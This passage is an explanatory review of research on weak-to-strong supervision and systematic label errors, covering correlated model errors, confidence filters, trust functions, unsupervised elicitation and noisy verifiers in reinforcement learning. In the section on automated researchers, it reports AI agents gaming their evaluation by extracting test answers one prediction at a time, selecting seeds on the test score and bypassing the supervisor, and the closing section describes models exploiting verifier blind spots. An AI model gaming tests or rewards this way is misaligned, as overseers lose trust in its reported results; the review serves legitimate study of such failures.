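Changing the question is more promising than repeating it. Ding found that part of GPT-4.1's confidence on GPQA came from a bias toward certain answer positions, which an overseer could expose by shuffling the options. Rewording the prompt was less effective. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. Only two or three students asked each question on average, so more varied prompts might have caught some of these errors.

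The value of different prompts probably depends on the task as well. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compared three sets of labels for each dataset, in which language models had marked the names of people, places and other things in text. On one dataset, different prompts produced different mixes of errors, so comparing the labels could expose some of them. On another, most of the errors in all three sets were missed names, which a comparison can't expose if the sets miss the same ones.

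### Asking a different model

A second model might not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They concluded that self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model.

Other studies found a lot of overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more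 accurate models, even when they had neither in common. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models.

The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things, so both can be true. Suppose model A makes 100 errors, all self-consistent. Model B answers 70 of those questions correctly and gets 30 wrong. On 18 of the 30, B gives the same wrong answer as A, and on 10 of those 18 it gives that answer in every sample. B also gets 20 questions wrong that A gets right.

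Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models get wrong, so their measure would be 18/30, or 60%. Tan and colleagues count all of A's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that B gets right, and require B to be consistent too, so their measure would be 10/100, or 10%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts every case in which at least one model is wrong, so its measure would be 18/120, or 15%, if each model answers each question once.

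The type of question matters too. Tan's models wrote their answers freely, which leaves many ways to be wrong, while Kim's chose from a list. Two mistaken models are much more likely to give the same answer when they choose from a list, whether by chance or because both are biased toward the same wrong option.

None of these percentages exactly measures what matters to an overseer who keeps only the labels that A and B agree on, which is the share of A's errors that B repeats when asked once (18% in the example). Tan's figure is closer to this than Kim's, but it is somewhat too low, because B can let an error through without repeating it in every sample. It also comes from a single pair of models, the second of which had five times as many parameters as the first. A much more capable second model answers most of the same questions correctly, so two models of similar ability would probably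 share more errors.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. The measure that Goel and colleagues used to adjust for this, CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions, and they would choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that they are no more alike than independent models, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also registers how sure the models are.)

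The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher in the more accurate groups. The trend also appeared within individual subjects, and harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Wrong answer keys may explain some of this effect. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer, and both studies will count this as a shared mistake. More accurate models should have more of these false shared mistakes. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain the whole effect, but neither study shows how much would remain without them.

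If these trends continue, comparing models will remove fewer of the errors that capable models still make. These models make fewer errors overall, so the number that the comparison misses may still fall. More recent results suggest that the overlap can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one. An overseer without true answers couldn't know in advance which model was best either, so the vote may still have been a reasonable choice. Ding's smaller test also found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

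A second model can also check answers by marking them instead of answering the questions itself, but this has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers, and each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

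### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues proposed a different way to use a second model, which they call a cross-model probe. The second model, or verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't write an answer of its own. One probe reads the first model's activations and another reads the verifier's. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{model}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

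The researchers chose λ, the weight on the verifier, by testing different values on a separate set of marked answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 when the probes were trained on SciQ, and from 0.73 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other question set. Across all the models and both question sets, the gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. Detection of inconsistent errors usually improved too, but by less, because it was already good.

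The improvement from adding a verifier depended on the verifier's size and model family. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 with a Qwen verifier and 0.845 with a Llama verifier. Verifiers of about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 (Qwen) and 0.879 (Llama). With the large Qwen verifier, the best value of λ was 1, which means the original model's activations added nothing useful.

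Much of the benefit of a large verifier may therefore come from its greater knowledge. In weak-to-strong training, the obvious candidate for the verifier is the strong student itself, before it has trained on any weak labels, since this wouldn't require a third, more capable model. But the probes and trust functions, which estimate the probability that a given label is right, both need answers that someone has marked correctly. For questions that nobody can mark, an overseer would have to train the probes on easier questions and hope that they still work on the harder ones. The probes trained on the other set of questions give some reason for hope, but trivia and school science are about equally easy to mark, so those results don't show whether probes trained on easy-to-mark questions work on hard-to-mark ones.

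### What a confidence filter leaves behind

Simple filtering can raise label accuracy considerably, even when many errors are systematic. Xu and colleagues tried a confidence check on BiomedCLIP's labels for images of lymph-node tissue. They kept a "cancer" label only if the model gave cancer a probability of at least 70%, and a "no cancer" label only if that probability was 3% or less. This kept about 51% of the images and raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%.

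For every 100,000 images, the filter would remove about 18,800 of the 27,200 wrong labels (69%) and 41% of the right ones. BiomedCLIP was therefore less confident, on average, where it was wrong, unlike the long-answer supervisor. However, the two cut-offs are very uneven and would be hard to choose well without some true labels.

The effect on students was much smaller, and it depended on how many clean expert labels they also had. With 10 or 20 clean labels, filtering lowered a student's AUROC by 0.005 to 0.007, because the student had little else to learn from and the filter removed half of its data. With 50 or more, filtering raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03.

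Most of that improvement came where BiomedCLIP's labels were already making the student worse. With 100 clean labels, a student trained only on those labels reached 0.868, while one also trained on 50,000 unfiltered BiomedCLIP labels reached 0.851. With 5,000 clean labels, BiomedCLIP's labels lowered the student's score by almost 0.1, and filtering could recover at most about a third of that drop. Filtering probably gave a real advantage only in a narrow range around 50 clean labels, where BiomedCLIP's labels still helped slightly.

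Giving confident labels more weight was no more reliable than dropping the less confident ones. On the skin-lesion images, it changed AUROC by between −0.03 and +0.04 compared with weighting all of BiomedCLIP's labels equally, and most of the changes were close to zero or negative.

The errors that the filter missed seem to have been more harmful than random errors. After filtering, 16.4% of the tissue labels were wrong, and students trained on them scored below 0.90 even with up to 1,000 clean labels added. Students whose labels had 27.2% random errors all scored above 0.93 with the same numbers of clean labels. An overseer who judged the filter by label accuracy alone would have expected the students trained on filtered labels to score higher. The filtered set was smaller, which may explain a little of the difference.

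## What extra information can tell these errors from correct labels?

No score computed from the answers and the supervisor's marks can distinguish exam A, in which 200 long answers wrongly pass, from exam B, in which those answers deserve to pass. Someone who knows the marking scheme could tell the exams apart in a few minutes. Half of the long answers in exam A are incorrect, so if this person re-marks ten of them at random, the chance of finding no mistake is about 1 in 1,000. If the ten were drawn from the whole exam instead, the chance would be about 11%.

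A few trusted labels can therefore help a lot if the overseer knows where to look for errors and can find someone able to grade the answers. People who supervise a more capable model may lack both that knowledge and a capable grader on the questions they care about most. Researchers have tried to get around this by using trusted labels from an easier or better understood task, or by using the strong student's existing knowledge.

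### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built their trust function from a small neural network, which estimates whether a weak label is correct from the supervisor's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. The method has five steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a source set that has trusted labels, such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
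2. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong and save the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of the answer. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. They train the small network to predict the mark from the activations.
4. The supervisor labels a target set of new questions, for which the overseer has no answers, and the network gives each label a trust score between 0 and 1.
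5. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The choice of activations matters a lot. In one test on chess puzzles, the AUROC was 0.96 with activations from the last layer and 0.77 with those from the first. Reading the last token of the question instead of the answer lowered the AUROC to 0.74.

In the multiple-choice tests, the trust function learned from MMLU and then scored labels on five other sets of questions, mostly about science. The methods differed most with OLMo2 models, where the supervisor had 1 billion parameters and the student 13 billion. This student's average accuracy was 73.8% before training. Every method kept the same number of labels.

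| How the researchers chose the labels | Student's accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.7% | 12% |
| Supervisor's confidence | 75.1% | 18% |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 76.7% | 39% |
| Confidence after five worked examples | 77.9% | 55% |
| Publicly available reward models | 78.4% | 62% |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 96% |
| True labels, for comparison | 81.2% | 100% |

These recovery figures use the untrained student's accuracy as the baseline. On PGR, even random selection scores 0.83, and the trust function scores 0.99. With Qwen3 models, the methods' results were much closer. For a 14-billion-parameter student, random selection recovered 87%, confidence 83% and the trust function 101%.

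In the fourth row of the table, recovery rose from 18% to 55% when the researchers showed the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its confidence. The apparent failure of confidence as a check may be partly due to a small model's unfamiliarity with the question format, which a few trusted examples can fix.

The trust function's averages are probably inflated. Its AUROC was at least 0.996 on three of the five target sets (the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA) but only 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. Nearly perfect detection is surprising for supervisors that answered fewer than half of the harder ARC questions correctly. A likely explanation is that the datasets overlap. MMLU has only about 16,000 questions of its own. The training set usually distributed with it has about 100,000, which come from other collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a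 source set of 100,000 and attribute the good results to its size. If they used the usual training set, their trust function was trained on the correct answers to many of the questions it later scored.

The results in mathematics don't have this problem. In one test, a small Gemma model supervised Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems, and the trust function was trained on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The student's accuracy was 45.8% before training. Training on randomly chosen labels, with no filtering, lowered it to 43.0%, and training on the labels in which the supervisor was most confident lowered it further, to 41.3%. The labels chosen by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels.

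In chess, using confidence sometimes worked as well as using the trust function, or better. With a Qwen3 supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, accuracy was 36.9% with confidence, 35.4% with the trust function and 36.3% with true labels. With OLMo2 models, the trust function was ahead of confidence by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Although 93% of the labels the trust function kept for the two larger students were correct, those students scored 12 to 13 points below students trained on true labels.

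Trust functions tend to keep easy examples, which can teach a student too little even when their labels are correct. In the Qwen3 chess tests, the selected puzzles had lower difficulty ratings than the pool they came from. The researchers measured the effect of difficulty by choosing puzzles at random with the same mix of ratings as the selected ones. Difficulty accounted for most of the benefit for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, but none of it for students with 8 or 14 billion. At least for the two larger students, the gain seems to come more from correct labels than from easy puzzles. But a filter can't supply correct labels for hard questions if the supervisor is right only on easy ones.

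In some of the Qwen3 chess tests, students did better with filtered weak labels than with true ones. One reason is that the "true" move in a puzzle isn't always the only good one. When the trust function kept a move that the dataset counted as wrong, the chess engine Stockfish often rated it higher than the official answer. Replacing these moves with the official ones slightly lowered the students' accuracy. But the largest student kept most of its gain over training on true labels, so that gain came mainly from the choice of puzzles.

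### Setting a threshold

An overseer also has to decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used true labels to set this number, which made for a fair comparison between methods but isn't possible in practice. They suggest choosing a cut-off from a small calibration set with trusted labels. For a cut-off θ, let $n(\theta)$ be the number of calibration labels that score at least θ, and $\hat r(\theta)$ the share of these that are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives an upper limit on the true error rate:

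$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}}$$

For any one cut-off chosen in advance, the true error rate is at most $U(\theta)$ with probability at least 1 − δ. The overseer picks the lowest cut-off for which $U(\theta)$ stays within a target.

In the chess test, the target was an error rate of 10%, δ was 0.1, and the calibration set had 3,000 puzzles. The chosen cut-off kept 474 of them, about 16%. For that many puzzles, the square-root term is 4.9 percentage points, so at most 5.1% of the kept labels could be wrong if the bound was to stay within the 10% target. On puzzles outside the calibration set, the error rate stayed below 10%.

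The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the overseer tries many cut-offs and takes the one that looks best. Correcting for 3,000 cut-offs means dividing δ by 3,000, which raises the square-root term for 474 puzzles to 10.4 points, above the target even if every kept label is correct. The lowest limit Uzunoğlu and colleagues could reach with the correction was 15.1%. Trying fewer cut-offs would help, as would choosing the cut-off on one half of the calibration set and testing it on the other.

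The calibration labels also have to come from the target task, where trusted labels are hardest to get. The limit applies to the number of errors, not their kind, so a set with 10% wrong labels meets it even if every wrong label is on a long incorrect answer that the supervisor passed.

### Would a trust function catch the long-answer supervisor?

The trust function should filter out these errors if the source set contains enough long answers. It would then learn that this supervisor's marks are always right on short answers but right only half the time on long ones. It would give the 600 short answers the highest scores, and a student trained on those would see no long answers and so no examples of the length rule. The student's judgement of long answers would depend on what it learned from the short ones and from pretraining. If the supervisor's activations contain some trace of whether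 a long answer is correct, the trust function could also keep some of the long answers.

Now suppose the source set has only short answers, perhaps because people find those easier to mark. The supervisor makes no mistakes on them, so the trust function gets no examples of the error it is meant to detect. It might still give long answers low scores because they look unfamiliar, but its training doesn't ensure this.

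Trust functions therefore need to transfer well. They transferred fairly well between question sets with the same format, but one trained on chess had an AUROC of 0.556 on multiple-choice answers, barely above chance. None of the tests covered questions that people can't grade.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report accuracy over all labels, but not separately for errors in which the supervisor was confident. Good average performance could come mostly from detecting the errors that are easiest to find. Tan and colleagues' activation probes were noticeably worse at detecting self-consistent errors than inconsistent ones, and trust functions use much the same kind of information as those probes.

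A simpler use of the trusted labels is to train the student on them, but none of the comparisons included this. It would be an important baseline, because Xu and colleagues found that students trained only on a modest number of expert labels often did better than students also trained on many weak ones.

### Using the supervisor to estimate the student's mistakes

Trust functions use trusted labels to filter the supervisor's answers. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, use them to give the supervisor a different job. Their supervisor is a type of model that they can refit as often as they like. Instead of labelling the student's data, it learns to predict how far off the student is. Each round goes as follows:

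1. The student makes predictions $f(x)$ for source examples whose true answers $y$ are known.
2. The supervisor's type of model learns to predict the student's errors, $f(x) - y$.
3. This model estimates the student's errors, $\hat g(x)$, on target inputs that have no labels.
4. The student moves its predictions on those inputs towards $f(x) - \eta\,\hat g(x)$, where η sets the size of the step.

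This can remove a bias even if the supervisor stays just as biased, because the bias applies only to the error that remains. For example, a supervisor might be so cautious that it always estimates half of the quantity it is trying to predict. If the true score is 10, it gives 5, and a student that imitates it also gives 5, however many labels it gets. In the new method, the supervisor estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 is 10 points too low, so the supervisor estimates 5, and with η = 1 the student moves up to 5. The student is now 5 points too low, so the supervisor estimates 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5.

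Yamamoto and Wainwright studied kernel ridge regression, a flexible regression method with a penalty on complicated functions, and gave the supervisor a penalty that was too large. They proved that, in the cases they constructed, the worst-case error of a student that imitates the supervisor stays above a fixed constant, whatever penalty the student uses and however many labels there are. With residual-as-teacher and a suitable penalty, the error goes to zero as the number of trusted labels grows, at the fastest rate any method could achieve (up to a constant). In simulations with small neural networks, imitation levelled off at a much higher error while residual-as-teacher kept improving. They also report supporting results on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

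The supervisor still has to be able to detect the error, at least weakly. Suppose a student has copied the length rule and gives every long answer a 1 (pass), when half of them deserve a 0. A model that can measure length but can't judge long answers would estimate the student's average error on them, which is 0.5. The student would then lower its score for every long answer to 0.5. It would no longer overrate long answers on average, but it would still give correct and incorrect ones the same score.

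The method needs a supervisor that can be refitted to new errors each round, so it suits small-model supervisors better than human ones. It also needs trusted labels on inputs similar enough to the target for the estimated errors to apply there, which is much the same requirement as for trust functions.

### Labels from the student alone

The other source of information is what the strong student learned in pretraining. The auxiliary confidence loss uses it alongside the supervisor's labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no supervisor and had a pretrained model label the data.

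Simply asking the model doesn't work well. On their three standard tests, a pretrained model's direct answers were often no better than guesses. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), instead looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels *D* as

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here $D_{-i}$ is all the labelled examples except *i*. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea that the model has already learned. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem that are both labelled "true". The weight α balances the two parts.

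There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts by giving random labels to about eight examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. ICM keeps the new label if the score rises. It may also keep a label that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely the further the score falls and the longer the search has run. The search can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels, so it usually recovers from bad initial labels.

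The table shows how accurate Llama 3 models were after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | True or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

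For the chatbot replies, ICM did better than ordinary human labels (one per example). For author gender, the 80.5% comes from true labels. Five people who tried this task were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that human supervisors lack.

The result on misconceptions is the most relevant to systematic errors. Many people confidently believe these misconceptions, which presumably appear often in pretraining data, yet the model mostly distinguished them from the truth. This result is more encouraging than those from Krestnikov's experiments with tiny models. However, the questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the Llama models had been trained on them.

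ICM's errors can't be random, because they follow the model's understanding of the task. But when the researchers put ICM's labels into prompts as examples, the models did better than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Most weak supervisors showed the opposite result. A plausible reason is that the model would have made ICM's errors anyway, so it learns nothing new from them, while random errors make the examples harder to follow. The comparison shows that a model's agreement with its own labels is poor evidence that they are right, though it doesn't show that such errors are harmless.

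ICM also cannot recover a labeling rule that the model has no way to know. Wen and colleagues made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance.

In their largest test, Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. The judge was another of Anthropic's reward models, so any mistakes it shared with the assistant would not have lowered the score. A blog post about the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant based on the older Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

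### When another pattern is more salient than the truth

ICM finds labels that follow one coherent idea, but a mistaken rule can be coherent too. If every long answer is labeled correct, a model can easily predict each label from the others. ICM's check for contradictions might help, since two long answers to the same question with different conclusions can't both be correct. It wouldn't help with a rule that always picks exactly one answer from each pair, such as "choose the longer one".

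In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such patterns mislead a model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. Because the feature was unrelated to correctness, a method that tracked correctness should have been unaffected by it.

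One of the three features was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with the chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement is more salient to a language model. It is also the most worrying of the three features, because human judgements are full of agreement and disagreement.

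They found stronger effects with naturally occurring features. One dataset contains statements by politicians and others, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, the answers from nearly every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from most methods matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. All of these methods did well when the salient feature was the one the researchers wanted, so an overseer who tested them only on such cases would miss the problem.

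Canavan and colleagues tested several kinds of method, including contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its opposite get confident, opposite scores, and bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. The tests didn't include ICM itself or any weak-to-strong method, so the results are only indirect evidence about those.

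They also tested a probe trained on easy examples with trusted labels, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. It too followed political leaning instead of accuracy. Correct labels on an easy task don't necessarily show the model which of several patterns to follow on a harder one. This is also a problem for trust functions, although MMLU is a far richer source than comparisons between numbers.

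Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to train a probe on labelled easy data and unlabelled hard data together, so that the easy labels could rule out irrelevant patterns. The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth even if the most salient pattern was something else. They weighted each probe by how well it agreed with the others or by how well it did on the easy data. Neither remedy worked reliably across the tests, although on the political statements, combinations of probes based on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) were the only method that tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning. Weighting by agreement seems especially fragile, because if most of the probes follow the same misleading pattern, the weighting will strengthen it.

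Two other tests are relevant to finding rare errors and detecting when a model is guessing. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, only the probe trained on number comparisons separated harmless from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, every method produced about the same confidence on both. High confidence from the student therefore doesn't show that its answer is correct, or that the question has a correct answer.

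### A search by AI agents

An overseer might do better by combining the student's knowledge with the weak labels, but there are many ways to do that. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for good ones. Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) supervised Qwen3 (4 billion) on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, including plain training on weak labels, training only on the labels in which the supervisor was confident, and unsupervised elicitation. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23, so the confidence filter reached at most 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could propose ideas, run experiments and share results. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

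Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The best trains a CCS probe on the student's activations and gives more weight to examples where the probe and the supervisor agree. It then adjusts the student so that its choices are confident and don't change when the two replies swap places. This removes any bias towards the reply that comes first, but it wouldn't remove a bias towards the longer reply, because swapping the replies doesn't change which one is longer.

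Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, comes closest to modelling systematic errors directly. It starts with the untrained student's own probability that a label is right, and estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example. It then combines the two with Bayes' rule. For a mark of "correct" on an exam answer, this would be

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

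where *p* is the student's probability that the answer is correct, *t* is the supervisor's rate of passing correct answers of this kind, and *f* is its rate of passing incorrect ones.

The method chooses *t* and *f* to fit the weak labels, given the student's probabilities. If the student rates about half of the long answers as incorrect and the supervisor passes every long answer, the best fit is *t* = *f* = 1. The formula then returns *p*, so the supervisor's marks on long answers have no effect. Its marks on short answers, where it is reliable, still count fully. Ignoring the long-answer marks is the right response to this supervisor, and the method does it without trusted labels. But if the student also rates nearly all long answers as correct, *p* is close to 1 and the errors remain.

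The other three methods mostly treat labels as reliable because they are easy to predict or learn:

- One (PGR 0.75) keeps labels that a simple classifier can predict from the student's activations, and labels that match those of similar examples.
- Another (0.68) trains first on the labels in which the supervisor is most confident, and then on all of them.
- The last (0.62) trusts labels more if the student's loss on them falls a lot during training.

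Errors caused by a preference for long answers would pass all of these tests. The methods' good scores therefore suggest that most of this supervisor's errors were of another kind, or at least that removing its less predictable errors was enough for a large gain. The scores aren't evidence that the methods can find errors that the supervisor makes confidently and that are easy to learn.

The agents also had information that a real overseer would lack. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR computed from true labels. The research team acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a tuning set. In some runs, agents tried many random seeds, kept the highest-scoring model and used it to train the next. Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On other tasks they bypassed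 the supervisor by picking the most common answer to each mathematics problem, or by running code to see if it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The remaining methods were still compared using scores from the same true labels, so some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 probably comes from selection.

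Tests on new tasks are a better guide. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. The second method they tried had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

The team then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people found more helpful. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method, but the research post identifies it as the one based on Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only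 for an immediate choice between A and B, and suspect that having it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

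## What happens when systematic errors are in the reward?

So far, the strong student has learned from fixed labels and could only copy a wrong label or resist it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The verifier, which takes the place of the weak supervisor, may be a program that compares answers with an answer key, a set of tests for code, or another language model.

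Suppose the long-answer supervisor becomes the verifier. At first, as in the exam, 40% of the model's answers are long and half are correct whatever their length, so the verifier wrongly passes 20% of all answers. Training then favours long answers, because they always pass, while short ones pass only if they are correct. If the model ends up writing only long answers and still gets half of them right, the verifier wrongly passes 50%, even though its rule hasn't changed. Training can also make a verifier's errors less frequent. If a verifier rejects correct answers in a certain format, the model can stop using that format.

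### Youden's J and random errors

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a correct answer that it doesn't reward. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct ones that do. Youden's J is the difference:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a verifier whose rewards are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0. J is negative if wrong answers earn rewards more often than correct ones. In the exam, the verifier passes every correct answer and 200 of the 500 wrong ones, so J is 0.6. Once the model writes only long answers, J is 0.

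With random errors, all wrong answers have the same chance of a reward, so if J is positive, the model can raise its reward only by being correct more often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to each question. GRPO scores each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, the simplest version of their result is

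$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so *p* falls whenever J is positive. With a J of 0.5, it takes roughly twice as many steps to fall as far as it would with a perfect verifier.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on Python problems with some of the rewards randomly changed. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of new problems.

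| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually reach 20.8%. The prediction that they would reach it also assumes no KL penalty, a common addition that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. With a KL penalty, the model settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point.

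False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Based on the formula, this is probably because most answers are wrong at first, so frequent false positives make the rewards vary more (σ is about 0.44, compared with 0.19 with false negatives), and the same J has less than half the effect.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that models can tolerate a good deal of random error. When they reversed the test results for every answer in 20% of groups, chosen at random, an 8-billion-parameter model ended within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean rewards, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost 3 points. Reversing 10% of results for individual answers did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. They drew new errors each time a question came up, which they note does not model a verifier's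 persistent blind spots.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) studied those blind spots directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so they could add errors to the verifier and still measure true accuracy at every step. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at roughly 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question.

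The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on 500 new questions.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
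| Rewards answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

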